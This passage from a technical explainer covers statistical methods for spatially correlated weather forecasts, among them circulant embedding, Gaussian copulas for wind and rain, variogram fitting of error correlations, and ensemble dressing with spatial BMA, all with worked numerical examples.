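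Circulant embedding avoids factorising the matrix by using the grid's regular spacing. For three grid points in a line, 50 km apart, again with r = 100 km, the correlation of E₁ is 0.607 between neighbours and 0.368 between the two ends. With a fourth point, the line can be joined into a ring, where distance is measured the shorter way round. The first point then has correlations of 1, 0.607, 0.368 and 0.607 with the four points. Each subsequent point has the same four correlations, shifted one place further. A matrix whose rows follow this pattern is called circulant.

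All circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors, which are waves around the ring. A correlated field on the ring is therefore a sum of waves with independent random amplitudes, and the eigenvalues are the variances of those amplitudes. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm for splitting a signal into waves, calculates all the eigenvalues from the first row of the matrix. For this matrix, they are 2.581, 0.632, 0.155 and 0.632.

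Graham, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of circulant embedding methods for sampling stationary random fields*, set out the simulation step by step. The forecaster draws one standard normal value for each wave, multiplies it by the square root of the wave's eigenvalue, adds up the waves with a second FFT and keeps only the points of the original grid. For the first two points of the example, the sums are

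w₁ = ½(√2.581 y₁ + √0.632 y₂ + √0.155 y₃ + √0.632 y₄)

w₂ = ½(√2.581 y₁ + √0.632 y₂ − √0.155 y₃ − √0.632 y₄)

where y₁ to y₄ are the standard normal draws. The variance of w₁ is ¼(2.581 + 0.632 + 0.155 + 0.632) = 1. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is ¼(2.581 + 0.632 − 0.155 − 0.632) = 0.607. Both are exactly the values required, so the method is exact at the grid points, unlike several older techniques for simulating large fields.

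On a map, the forecaster has to join the grid up in both directions, which roughly quadruples the number of points. In *Smoothed Circulant Embedding with Applications to Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods for PDEs*, Istratuca and Teckentrup (2023) give the number of operations as proportional to s log s, where s is the number of points in the enlarged grid, or to n log n for a fixed degree of enlargement. The German grid would grow to 840 × 920 points, for which s log₂ s is about 15 million. Even if each simulation needs several times that many operations, it takes about a second.

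The method can fail if joining up the grid produces a negative eigenvalue, because an amplitude can't have a negative variance. This is more likely with very smooth fields. If the correlation in the three-point example were exp(−(d/100)²), it would be 0.779 at 50 km and 0.368 at 100 km, and one of the four eigenvalues would be 1 − 2(0.779) + 0.368 = −0.19. A big enough ring fixes this, with the correlations for the extra points taken from the same formula. Rings of six and eight points still have a negative eigenvalue, but with ten points all of them are positive. Graham and colleagues prove that a large enough enclosing grid always works under mild conditions, which the exponential correlation satisfies. The enlargement needed grows only logarithmically with the number of grid points per range.

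Some users set negative eigenvalues to zero instead. *PhysDEM* (2026), a paper on generating physical fields from scarce measurements, notes that this makes the covariance an approximation. In the four-point ring, setting the −0.19 eigenvalue to zero would raise the variance at each point from 1 to 1.05. Spatial NGR requires unit variance, so every site's predictive variance would be 5% too large unless the forecaster rescaled the field before multiplying by D.

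Circulant embedding also requires a regular grid and a correlation that depends only on the separation between points. P meets the second requirement, but the full covariance matrix Σ does not, because the predictive standard deviations differ from place to place. The forecaster can therefore simulate the standardised field by FFT and then apply D, which takes one multiplication per grid point. Simulating the nugget term E₂ only requires drawing an independent random number at each point.

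### Quantities that are not normal

Wind speed cannot be negative and has a skewed distribution, so a mean plus a scaled normal error is a poor description of it. The Gaussian copula approach keeps the correlated normal field but changes how it becomes weather. Möller and colleagues used it to join five quantities at one station: maximum and minimum temperature, pressure, rainfall and wind speed. The same steps join one quantity at several sites:

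1. Draw correlated standard normal values z₁, …, z_n with correlation matrix C.
2. Convert each to a probability, uᵢ = Φ(zᵢ).
3. Take the value that the forecast for the site gives to that probability, yᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(uᵢ).

Because zᵢ is standard normal, uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, so applying the inverse distribution function to uᵢ produces a draw from Fᵢ. Each site therefore keeps its marginal distribution, whatever its shape. The variance of zᵢ must again be 1, since otherwise Φ(zᵢ) would not be uniform.

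The standardised errors from the three-site example, 1.0, 0.127 and 0.336, correspond to probabilities of 0.84, 0.55 and 0.63. Suppose the wind speed forecast at site i has the distribution function Fᵢ(y) = 1 − exp(−(y/λᵢ)²), with λᵢ equal to 6, 8 and 10 m/s at the three sites. The inverse at probability u is λᵢ√(−ln(1 − u)), so the simulated wind speeds are 8.1, 7.2 and 10.0 m/s. If Fᵢ is normal, the third step reduces to μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ. Spatial NGR is therefore the special case of the Gaussian copula approach in which all marginals are normal.

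C is the correlation matrix of the normal values, which can differ considerably from the correlations of the weather itself. One reason is that the normal values describe what the forecast did not predict. At Seattle–Tacoma airport, Möller and colleagues estimated a correlation of only 0.24 between the normal values for daily minimum and maximum temperature. Both temperatures rise and fall with the seasons, but the marginal forecasts already account for this, so the shared seasonal variation does not enter C.

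The other reason is that a curved transformation changes the ordinary correlation coefficient. If y = exp(z) at two sites and the normal values have a correlation of ρ, the correlation of the y values is

(exp(ρ) − 1) / (e − 1)

For ρ = 0.6 this is 0.48. A forecaster who estimated 0.48 from the y values and used it in C would produce simulated values with a correlation of only 0.36. Rank correlations avoid this problem because the transformation preserves the order of the values. *COBASE* therefore estimates Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and converts it into the correlation of the normal field.

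A Gaussian copula also makes the most extreme events at different sites nearly independent. With ρ = 0.6, if one site has a value in its top 10%, the chance that the other does too is about 39%. For the top 1% it is about 19%, and for the top 0.1% about 9%. This could understate flood risk if the heaviest rain tends to come from storms that cover a whole catchment. Möller and colleagues accept the criticism but consider it secondary for everyday forecasting, partly because the ensemble, and so the marginal forecasts, would probably give some sign of an extreme event. They suggest a different copula where joint extremes are the main concern.

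### Rain and its many zeros

Rainfall is harder to model because many observations are exactly zero. Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting (2008), in *Probabilistic quantitative precipitation field forecasting using a two-stage spatial model*, used daily totals from the Pacific Northwest, 66% of which were zero. The model therefore needs a rule to determine when it rains.

The Gaussian copula already contains such a rule. Suppose that a site has a 60% chance of staying dry. Its distribution function jumps to 0.6 at zero, so every probability up to 0.6 gives a total of zero, as does every normal value up to Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25. The normal field has a value at every site, but it is latent, meaning that rain gauge measurements only partly determine it. On a wet day, the measured total determines the normal value, but on a dry day we know only that the value was 0.25 or less. Nearby sites have similar normal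 values, so the simulated dry sites cluster together as they do in real weather.

With one latent field, the amount of rain depends on how far the normal value lies above the threshold. A site that only just crosses it gets very little rain, so rain always fades out gradually towards the edge of a wet area. Berrocal and colleagues instead use separate fields for occurrence and amount. The occurrence field is

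W(s) = m(s) + ε(s)

and it rains at site s if W(s) is above zero. The mean m(s) depends on the weather model's forecast for the site, and ε is a correlated normal field with unit variance, so the chance of rain is Φ(m(s)). The amount comes from a second correlated normal field Z with its own range. At the wet sites, the forecaster calculates

Y(s) = G_s⁻¹(Φ(Z(s)))

where G_s is a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive quantities, whose mean and variance also depend on the forecast. Y is the cube root of the rainfall, because the gamma distribution fits the cube root well, so the last step is to cube it.

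Suppose three sites have m = 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, which correspond to chances of rain of 69%, 34% and 42%. If ε takes the values 1.0, 0.127 and 0.336 from the earlier example, W is 1.5, −0.27 and 0.14, so it rains at the first and third sites and stays dry at the second. If Z is then −0.5 at the first site and 0.8 at the third, their rainfall amounts are the 31st and 79th percentiles of their wet-day distributions. Because the forecaster simulates the two fields separately, the third site can get a lot of rain for a wet day there even though its W only just crossed the threshold.

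Berrocal and her co-authors simulated both fields on a grid of about 10,000 cells using circulant embedding, which was fast enough for daily forecasting. They compared the method with an earlier model that uses a single latent field, cuts it off at zero and raises it to a power to obtain the amount. Even at single sites, the earlier model fit heavy rain poorly because the observed totals had a longer tail than its distribution. The better version of that model had a mean CRPS of 5.53 hundredths of an inch at single sites, against 5.12 for the two-field model.

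## How is the spatial correlation estimated, and when is one correlation function too simple?

Spatial NGR adds two parameters to the single-site forecasts: θ, the nugget's share of the error variance, and the range r. Forecasters estimate both from recent standardised errors using a variogram. The same two values apply to the whole map and to every kind of weather in the training period.

### From station errors to a variogram

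The variogram is half the expected squared difference between the errors at two sites, as a function of the distance between them. Standardised errors have mean 0 and variance 1, so if their correlation is ρ,

γ = ½ E(ẽᵢ − ẽⱼ)² = ½(1 + 1 − 2ρ) = 1 − ρ

Two stations whose errors always agree have γ = 0, and two with unrelated errors have γ = 1. Substituting the exponential correlation gives the curve to be fitted:

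γ(d) = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − exp(−d/r)) for d > 0

Feldmann and colleagues estimated θ and r in four steps, which they repeated each day using the latest 25 days of data:

1. Calculate the standardised error for each station and training day.
2. For each pair of stations, take half the squared difference between the two errors on each day, and average over the days.
3. Sort the pairs by distance into bins with about the same number of pairs in each, and average within each bin.
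4. Fit the curve to the bin averages.

If two stations have errors of 1.2 and 0.4 on some day, that day contributes ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 to the pair's average. Single values like this are very noisy. If the errors are normal, their difference has variance 2γ, so half its square has mean γ and standard deviation √2 γ, or 141% of the mean. But about 340 German stations reported on a typical day, which gives roughly 58,000 values to average per day and 1.4 million over the window. The averages are less precise than they would be with that many independent values, because each station belongs to hundreds of pairs and one weather system can affect many pairs at once.

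Biases at individual stations distort the estimated correlation. If a regional NGR fit leaves the standardised errors 0.5 too high on average at one station and 0.5 too low at its neighbour, this adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 to the pair's variogram value. The errors then appear less correlated than they are. The NGR version with local averages removes most of this distortion before the variogram is calculated.

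### Nugget, sill and range

Gel and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to errors in degrees instead of standardised errors, so the curve's height is in squared degrees. They used 48-hour temperature forecasts for the US Pacific Northwest, with 56,488 observations on 102 days between January and June 2000.

Just above zero distance, their fitted curve has a height of 0.51 °C², called the nugget. The curve then climbs steeply and gradually levels off towards the sill of 7.71 °C², the sum of the nugget and a continuous variance of 7.2 °C². The sill equals the total error variance at a site, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 °C. The range determines how quickly the curve climbs, and is the distance, here 114 km, at which the curve has covered 63% of the way from the nugget to the sill.

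In spatial NGR the sill is 1 by construction, so the nugget is θ. Dividing the values for 2000 by their sill gives θ = 0.07.

Berrocal and colleagues later fitted separate curves for land and ocean in the same region for each of their eight ensemble members, using the 25 days before a forecast issued on 14 February 2004. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates among the members.

| | Land | Ocean |
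|---|---|---|
| Nugget | 2.20–2.35 °C² | 0.98–1.12 °C² |
| Continuous variance | 5.37–7.25 °C² | 5.10–6.98 °C² |
| Range | 105–163 km | 211–312 km |
| Nugget as a share of the sill | 24–29% | 13–17% |

Errors over the ocean stay correlated over about twice the distance, and the nugget is less than half as large, presumably because temperature varies less locally over water.

The land nuggets are more than four times the value for 2000. The two studies used different forecasts and training periods, and the earlier one pooled land stations with ships. The nugget is also hard to estimate in any network because no two stations are at zero distance, so the fit has to extrapolate from the closest pairs.

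### Fitting the curve

The fit in step 4 minimises a weighted sum of squares:

S(θ, r) = Σ n_l [(γ̂_l − γ(d_l)) / γ(d_l)]²

The sum runs over the bins. In bin l, n_l is the number of pairs, γ̂_l is the average from step 3 and d_l is the distance. No formula gives the minimum, so a computer searches for it. Feldmann and colleagues kept r below 890 km, the largest distance in their region.

Dividing by γ(d_l) makes the fit depend on relative errors. This suits the noise, whose standard deviation is proportional to γ. It also gives more weight to short distances, where the curve is low. The following made-up example has four bins with equal numbers of pairs:

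| Distance | Bin average | Curve with θ = 0.1, r = 100 km | Curve with θ = 0.2, r = 120 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 75 km | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 150 km | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 300 km | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

If we omit the common factor n_l, S is 0.003 for the first curve and 0.017 for the second. The 25 km bin contributes about four fifths of the second curve's total. Without the division, the 300 km bin would have contributed the most.

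Short distances deserve this weight because users of the forecast need temperature differences between sites. If two sites have the same predictive standard deviation σ, the difference between their temperatures has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ) = 2σ²γ. If the fitted γ is 0.25 and the true value is 0.20, this variance is 25% too large. The same error of 0.05 changes the variance by only about 5% when the true γ is 0.95.

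In the 2004 example, the exponential curve fitted well up to about 400 km and less well beyond. Berrocal and colleagues regard this as typical and no cause for concern. That is reasonable for nearby sites, but weak correlations at long distances matter for averages over a large area. With 100 stations and a standard deviation of 2 °C at each, the average has a standard deviation of 0.20 °C if the errors are independent and 0.49 °C if the errors at every pair of stations have a correlation of 0.05. A forecaster who needs a national average, for instance to predict heating demand, should also check how well the curve fits at long distances.

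### Maximum likelihood and the Matérn family

Maximum likelihood skips the bins and works with the errors directly. It chooses the θ and r that minimise

Σ (log det P + ẽₜᵀ P⁻¹ ẽₜ)

where the sum runs over the training days, ẽₜ is the vector of standardised errors on day t and P is their correlation matrix. In ideal conditions this makes better use of the data. But each trial value of θ and r requires factorising P, and a few bad measurements can have a large influence. If two close stations have a correlation of 0.9 and a faulty thermometer makes their errors differ by 3, that difference adds 3²/(2 × 0.1) = 45 to the second term. With a correlation of 0.5 it would add only 9, so the fault pushes the fit towards weaker correlations.

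In the German study, maximum likelihood estimation gave slightly worse spatial forecasts than the variogram fit. Feldmann and colleagues do not report how much worse.

They also tried a more flexible curve. The Matérn family of correlation functions has an additional parameter ν, which controls how smoothly the field varies from point to point:

C(d) = (1 − θ) (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) x^ν K_ν(x), with x = √(2ν) d/r

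Here Γ is the gamma function and K_ν is a modified Bessel function, both available in standard software. Setting ν = ½ gives the exponential correlation function. With ν = 3/2 and no nugget, the correlation at a tenth of the range is 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the exponential, so the simulated field is much smoother at short distances.

The extra parameter did not improve the German forecasts, possibly because ν mainly affects the curve at distances of a few kilometres, where a network has few station pairs and the nugget already absorbs much of the misfit. The result also does not show whether one curve suits the whole country, because a Matérn correlation, like the exponential, depends only on distance.

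### Checking the correlation at pairs of nearby stations

A correlation that depends only on distance is the same in every place and every direction. Direction seems to matter little, at least in the Pacific Northwest, where an earlier comparison cited by Berrocal and colleagues found no significant difference between the north–south and east–west variograms of temperature errors.

To test whether place matters, Feldmann and colleagues looked at temperature differences between neighbouring stations. The covariance, ρσᵢσⱼ, again enters twice with a minus sign, so the predictive variance of the difference is

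Var(yᵢ − yⱼ) = σᵢ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ + σⱼ²

The difference is also normal, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ, so it has a PIT value too. In the road example, stations A and B have means of 2 and 1 °C, standard deviations of 1.5 and 2 °C, and a correlation of 0.546. The predicted difference has a mean of 1 °C and a variance of 2.25 − 3.28 + 4 = 2.97, which gives a standard deviation of 1.72 °C. If A is actually 3.5 °C warmer than B, the PIT is Φ(2.5/1.72) = 0.93. A forecast that treated the errors as independent would have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C and a PIT of 0.84.

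If the assumed correlation is too weak, the predicted differences are too uncertain and the PIT values cluster around 0.5. If it is too strong, the PIT values cluster near 0 and 1. For each station, the researchers averaged the distance of the PIT from 0.5 over all days and all neighbours within 50 km. Perfect calibration gives an average of 0.25, because the PIT is then uniform and its distance from 0.5 is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

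For normal errors without bias, the expected value of this average is

arctan(s)/π

where s is the true standard deviation of the difference divided by the predicted one. When the two sites have equal variances, s = √((1 − ρ_true)/(1 − ρ_forecast)). If the true correlation is 0.6, a forecast that assumes independence scores 0.18 and one that assumes 0.8 scores 0.30.

The check only works if the single-site forecasts are well calibrated. A local bias or a predictive distribution that is too narrow pushes PIT values towards 0 or 1, which can look like excessive correlation. The researchers therefore ran the check on the locally adaptive version of NGR.

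Averaged over Germany, spatial NGR came closest to 0.25 among the methods compared. But on the map, the fitted correlations were too weak over the North German Plain and too strong near the Alpine foothills and around the lower mountain ranges. This is physically plausible, because neighbouring stations on flat land tend to lie in the same air, while a mountain valley may fill with cold air that never reaches the slope above it.

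A good national average can hide such errors. Suppose the true correlation between neighbours is 0.8 on the plain and 0.4 in the foothills, but the fitted curve gives 0.6 in both. The check then yields 0.20 on the plain and 0.28 in the foothills, and their average of 0.24 looks nearly perfect. With σ = 2 °C, the forecast standard deviation of the temperature difference between neighbours is 1.79 °C in both regions, when it should be 1.26 °C on the plain and 2.19 °C in the foothills. For a road where frost is unlikely at any one station, the forecast would overstate the chance of frost somewhere along the route on the plain and understate it in the foothills.

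### Letting the correlation vary from place to place

The simplest remedy is to divide the map and fit each part separately, as Berrocal and colleagues did with land and ocean. For the ensemble member based on the Canadian global model, the estimated error correlation at a distance of 200 km is 0.16 on land and 0.37 over the ocean, so a single curve would misrepresent at least one of them. The researchers were satisfied with their results but did not compare them with those from a single curve, so the size of the gain is unknown. Simulating land and ocean separately also makes the errors on either side of the coast independent, which can leave a visible break in the map.

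Feldmann avoids the break in an extension to global forecasts. Each site has a length scale ℓ, with one value for land and another for sea, and the correlation between sites i and j is

[ℓᵢℓⱼ / L²]^(3/2) M(d/L), with L² = (ℓᵢ² + ℓⱼ²)/2

where M is a Matérn correlation function. For two sites on the same kind of surface, the first factor is 1 and L is their common length scale. For one site on land and one at sea, L lies between the two scales and the first factor is below 1. With scales of 130 and 250 km, for example, L is 199 km and the factor is 0.74. Errors on opposite sides of a coast are therefore less correlated than errors on the same side, but they are not independent. The formula also guarantees that no weighted sum of errors has a negative variance.

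The model measures the distance between two locations in a straight line through the Earth rather than along its surface. A Matérn correlation is valid with surface distances only if ν is at most ½, and Feldmann's estimates of ν were around 1 for both land and sea. The choice makes little practical difference, because the correlations fall to near zero within about 1,000 km, and over that distance the straight line is only 1 km shorter.

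Feldmann tested the model on two-day temperature forecasts for 2018, in blocks of 25 neighbouring grid points. It lowered the energy score, a joint counterpart of the CRPS, from 2.967 °C for independent random draws to 2.955 °C. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, perhaps partly because neighbouring grid points were up to 278 km apart, which left little correlation to restore. The comparison did not include a model with one length scale for both land and sea, so it does not show what separate scales contribute.

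A second experiment did isolate the effect of local fitting. Feldmann used three-day forecasts for Europe to compare one Matérn curve for the whole continent with a separate curve for each block of nine grid points. Local curves improved the CRPS of a block's maximum temperature from 0.575 to 0.566 °C and that of its minimum from 0.626 to 0.623 °C. So the correlation does vary within Europe, but adapting to that variation improved these forecasts by less than 2% on this coarse grid, with points 1.5 degrees apart. The German findings concern stations within 50 km of each other, where the gain could be larger.

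### Fields from differential equations

Dividing the map into blocks becomes awkward when the correlation changes gradually. Pereira, Clarotto and Desassis (2026), in *Prediction of Spatio-Temporal Data on Meshed Surfaces Using Advection-Diffusion SPDEs*, describe an alternative based on stochastic partial differential equations (SPDEs), which are differential equations driven by random noise. A field with a Matérn correlation solves the equation

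(κ² − Δ)^(α/2) Z = τW

where W is noise with no spatial correlation and Δ, the Laplace operator, measures how far a point's value lies from the average around it. A larger κ gives a shorter range, α determines the smoothness and τ sets the variance.

The case α = 2, which corresponds to ν = 1 on a flat map, is easy to picture on a square grid with spacing h. The equation then says that

Z = (sum of the four neighbouring values + noise) / (4 + κ²h²)

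at every grid point. Each value is thus linked directly only to points nearby. As a result, the inverse of the covariance matrix consists almost entirely of zeros, with at most 13 other entries per row. For the German model's 194,081 grid points, this means about 2.5 million entries to store instead of 38 billion. The range can also vary across the map if κ does, for instance with a larger κ in the mountains. Because the equation itself generates the field, its covariance matrix is automatically valid.

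Pereira and colleagues add a term that carries the field along with the wind, so a disturbance upwind is related to a later disturbance downwind. They applied this to measurements of atmospheric aerosols, not to forecast errors. In weather postprocessing, Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir use SPDE-based fields in *Spatially adaptive probabilistic weather forecasting for temperature* to let the bias-correction coefficients vary smoothly over the map, which allows corrected forecasts between stations. They still use a Gaussian copula for the dependence between errors. Neither study measures how much an SPDE model of the errors would improve on the exponential curve.

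### Correlations that depend on the weather

A curve fitted to 25 days describes the average over those days. On a windy, overcast night the air is well mixed, and forecast errors may be similar over a wide area. On a calm, clear night each valley may cool at its own rate. The fitted range would then be too short for the windy night and too long for the calm one.

The evidence that spatial correlation changes over time is mixed. Berrocal and colleagues found that their estimates varied smoothly from one day to the next and suggest that a single estimate from the previous year might do. Feldmann tested a similar idea with correlations calculated directly from past errors, without fitting a curve. Correlations from the latest 50 days gave an energy score of 2.958 °C, compared with 2.976 °C for those from the whole previous year. This points to a small seasonal change. But the Matérn model,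 also fitted to the whole previous year, did as well as the 50-day correlations.

With either kind of window, the estimated correlation doesn't depend on whether the forecast is for a calm night or a gale. One way to adapt it to the day's weather is to take the rank order from that day's ensemble. Another is to make the parameters of a copula depend on predictors such as the forecast wind speed. Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Generalized Linear Models for Conditional Vine Copulas*, do this with vine copulas, which build a joint distribution out of copulas for two quantities at a time. For three quantities, one copula joins the first and second, another joins the second and third, and the last describes the dependence that remains between the first and third once the second is known.

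Each of these copulas has its own Kendall's tau, and a linear formula relates it to the predictors. If tau were 0.2 on calm nights and 0.6 on windy ones, a Gaussian copula would have correlations of 0.31 and 0.81. Gradient boosting fits the coefficients by starting them all at zero and changing them in small steps, so the coefficients of predictors that do not help can stay at zero.

Jobst and colleagues applied the method to dependence over time, and only to a few quantities. Applying it to a station network would be difficult because a vine for n sites needs n(n − 1)/2 copulas, each with its own coefficients. The 514 German stations would need 131,841 copulas, while the exponential model describes the same pairs with two parameters.

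Jobst's related method in *D-Vine GAM Copula based Quantile Regression with Application to Ensemble Postprocessing* (2023) replaces the linear formula with smooth curves. It forecasts one quantity, using copulas to describe how that quantity depends on its predictors, and this dependence can vary over time or space. The method therefore improves the marginal distributions but does not supply a joint one.

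Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, study a joint forecast of two quantities at one station, the eastward and northward components of the wind. Their baseline is a two-variable version of NGR whose correlation depends on the forecast wind speed and direction through

ρ/√(1 − ρ²) = η

where η is a linear formula in the predictors. Any value of η gives a correlation between −1 and 1. For example, η = 0.75 gives ρ = 0.6. In tests at 60 German stations, more flexible models outperformed this baseline, and a neural network and the most flexible vine copula did best. Because the baseline's correlation already varied with the weather, these improvements do not measure the benefit of that feature. The same approach could in principle make the range r of a spatial error field depend on the day's forecast, but none of these studies tried it.

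### Fronts in the wrong place

Some forecast errors are mainly errors of position. Suppose a cold front separates air masses that differ by 8 °C, and the weather model places the front 50 km too far east. The forecast is 8 °C too cold in a strip 50 km wide and roughly correct elsewhere. These errors are much more strongly correlated along the front than across it, and they stop abruptly at the edges of the strip. A Gaussian error field whose correlation depends only on distance rarely produces such a pattern. Adding one to the forecast makes it warmer or colder in places but leaves the front where the model put it.

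Berrocal and colleagues suggest splitting each error field into a displacement, a distortion, a change in amplitude and a remainder. Separate statistical models would describe the first three, and the simulated field would supply only the remainder. They think this could produce sharper forecasts that are still calibrated. They did not try it, however, and warn that it may need more training data than is practical.

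### The nugget and rough maps

Simulated temperature maps look rougher than the maps forecasters know from weather models, mostly because of the nugget. One set of land estimates from 2004 has a nugget of 2.20 °C², a continuous variance of 5.37 °C² and a range of 105 km. At neighbouring grid points 12 km apart, the difference between simulated errors would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 2.20) = 2.1 °C from the nugget alone, compared with 1.1 °C from the continuous part alone.

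Gel and colleagues argue that the roughness is realistic because it matches the variation in measurements. Weather models smooth out some of that variation, and a single best forecast also resembles an average of many possible outcomes, which is smoother than any one of them. Gel and colleagues expect forecasters would need time to get used to the rougher maps.

Berrocal and colleagues note that users can leave the nugget out of the simulation. This makes the map smoother but removes part of the predictive variance at each site. With the 2004 values, the nugget is 29% of the total variance, so leaving it out lowers the standard deviation by 16%. Intervals meant to contain 90% of thermometer readings would then contain only about 83%.

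Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of the actual air temperature should exclude thermometer error but include very local weather variation, which can decide whether a particular bridge freezes. The variogram cannot separate the error from the local variation, because both are uncorrelated between stations. That would require other information, such as the known accuracy of the instruments.

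## Which forecast should the error field be added to?

Spatial NGR adds its error field to a weighted average of the ensemble members. Two earlier methods came from the University of Washington. Geostatistical output perturbation (GOP) adds an error field to a single model run, while spatial BMA adds one to an ensemble member picked at random. This choice affects whether the forecast uncertainty changes from day to day and whether the simulated maps can show two different versions of tomorrow's weather.

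### GOP: one model run with a fixed spread

Gel and colleagues designed GOP for organisations that could run a weather model but not an ensemble. By 2003, thousands of organisations were running regional models, often on desktop computers, with starting conditions of about ten million numbers from a large weather centre. One established way to create an ensemble is to perturb the observations used to compute the starting conditions and recompute them each time, but local users typically lacked the observations and the computing power. Simple perturbations of the starting conditions usually upset the model atmosphere's thermal balance and can make the run unstable.

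GOP perturbs the model's output instead:

Y = a + bF + E₁ + E₂

F is the forecast map, and a and b correct its bias. E₁ and E₂ are the correlated and uncorrelated errors, as in spatial NGR, but measured in degrees. The fitted values for the Pacific Northwest, with temperatures in kelvin, were a = 1.6 and b = 0.995, which raise a forecast of 286 K by only 0.2 degrees. Because the simulated errors resemble past forecast errors, they also account for faults in the model's physics, which perturbing the starting conditions does not.

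The drawback is that the spread is fixed. With the error variance of 7.71 °C² that Gel and colleagues estimated, the 90% interval is 9.1 °C wide at every site on every day, and refitting the model changes this width only slowly. Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *The Geostatistical Output Perturbation (GOP) Method and Bayesian Dressing*, add that GOP uses only one ensemble member and ignores changes in the members' relative skill.

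How much this matters depends on how well the ensemble spread predicts the size of the error. For two-day forecasts in the same region, Raftery and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between the daily average ensemble range and the daily average absolute error for temperature, but 0.42 for pressure. GOP therefore discards little information about short-range temperature errors and more about pressure errors. Gel and her co-authors suggested using BMA to make the variance change with the ensemble.

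### Adding errors to every member

Adding a GOP field to each member of an ensemble, which meteorologists call dressing the ensemble, counts some of the uncertainty twice. Suppose the ensemble mean has an error variance of 6 and the members scatter around it with a variance of 2. If the scatter is independent of the mean's error, a single member has an error variance of 8. Dressing every member with errors of variance 8 gives a total variance of 2 + 8 = 10, when the correct value is 6.

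Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, proposed dressing each ensemble member with the errors of the best member, which are smaller. For each past forecast, they find the member closest to what happened and store its errors. They then add errors drawn from this archive to each member of today's forecast. Drawing a complete set of errors from one past date preserves the correlations between them.

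The best member is hard to identify because one that matches the temperature in London on day 4 may be wrong everywhere else. Roulston and Smith therefore compared the members over the full ten days. With this method, the dressed 51-member ensemble scored better than a dressed single forecast at four European stations at lead times beyond four days. When they chose the best member by its day-4 temperature alone, the stored errors for that day were too small, and the dressed ensemble usually scored worse than the single forecast.

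Judging members on many quantities causes the opposite problem. Wang and Bishop, in *Ensemble Augmentation with a New Dressing Kernel*, compared 16 members using winds around the globe over ten days. The best member's error variance was only 10% smaller than the worst member's, so dressing with its errors made the ensemble too wide. They instead calculate the covariance matrix Q that the added errors should have. Let C_ens be the covariance of the members and C_err that of the ensemble mean's errors, both averaged over a season. Two dressed members should differ from each other as much as a dressed member differs from the observation:

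2(C_ens + Q) = (C_ens + Q) + C_err, so Q = C_err − C_ens

In the one-site example, Q is 6 − 2 = 4, which gives the correct total of 6.

With several sites, the subtraction can produce negative variances. Suppose that at each of two sites, the ensemble mean has an error variance of 6 and the members have a variance of 4. Between the sites, the errors have a covariance of 1 and the members have a covariance of 3.9. Q then has variances of 2 and a covariance of −2.9. This gives the average of the two sites a variance of (2 − 2.9)/2 = −0.45, because the ensemble already overstates the uncertainty of the average. For the difference between the sites, the ensemble has a variance of only 0.2 when it should have 10. Wang and Bishop keep the average unchanged and add errors only to the difference, warming one site and cooling the other.

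The conference paper treats each lead time separately. *Improvement of ensemble reliability with a new dressing kernel* (Wang and Bishop, 2005) uses four-dimensional perturbations, which cover time as well as space. As in best-member dressing, the statistics of the added errors stay the same all season.

### Spatial BMA

BMA does not require the forecaster to identify the best member. It treats each member's weight as the probability that this member is best. Berrocal and colleagues combined these weights with GOP's error fields. Each simulated map takes three steps:

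1. Draw a member at random, with probabilities equal to the BMA weights.
2. Simulate a correlated and an uncorrelated error field, using the variogram parameters for that member and a variance reduced by the member's deflation factor.
3. Add both fields to the member's bias-corrected forecast.

In the forecast issued on 14 February 2004, the member based on the US Navy's global model had a weight of 0.27 on land, so about 27 of every 100 simulated maps would start from that member's forecast. The members based on the Australian and Taiwanese models had weights that rounded to 0.00, so their forecasts would almost never be used. With a one-member ensemble, spatial BMA reduces to GOP, and at a single site it reduces to ordinary BMA.

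BMA estimates the weights as if a different member could be best at each station on the same day, but step 1 of the simulation picks one member for the whole map. The weights are therefore only a rough guide to how often each member's entire map is best.

### The deflation factor

The deflation factor prevents the double counting described above. Let m_k be the bias-corrected forecast of member k at a site, w_k its weight, and σ₀² the variance of BMA's normal distributions, which is the same for every member. If the temperature y follows the BMA forecast, a forecaster who always uses member k will have an expected squared error of

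E(y − m_k)² = σ₀² + Σ_j w_j (m_j − m_k)²

The sum is the price of using member k on days when another member is best. GOP's variance for member k, v_k, is an estimate of the whole right-hand side, averaged over the training period. The deflation factor is

δ_k = σ₀² / v_k

Since the sum can't be negative, δ_k should be at most 1. It should be close to 1 for an accurate member and lower for one that often strays from the others. For the Canadian member on land, σ₀² was 7.78 °C² and v_k was 2.32 + 6.06 = 8.38 °C², so the factor was 0.93. Over the ocean, the factors ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

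The Navy member on land had a factor of 1.03, which would mean that its errors were larger on the days when it was the best member. Berrocal and colleagues attribute this value to the variogram fit, which seems to have set the sill too low, at 7.57 °C². Forecasters estimate σ₀² and v_k separately, so the ratio can exceed 1, and here a 3% error in the sill was enough to cause that.

The anomaly does not affect calibration at single sites, because multiplying v_k by δ_k gives σ₀² whatever the value of v_k. But a poor variogram fit can distort the correlations. The low sill may partly explain why the Navy member had the shortest range and the largest nugget share of the eight land members.

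Deflation also shrinks both parts of the error field equally. Over the ocean, it reduces the nugget of the member based on the British model from 0.98 to 0.81 °C². Thermometers are no more accurate when a particular member is best, so taking most of the reduction from the correlated part would be more realistic.

### How the covariance depends on the day's weather

The covariance between sites i and j in spatial BMA has two terms:

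Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = σ₀² Σ_k w_k ρ_k(d_ij) + Σ_k w_k (m_ki − m̄ᵢ)(m_kj − m̄ⱼ)

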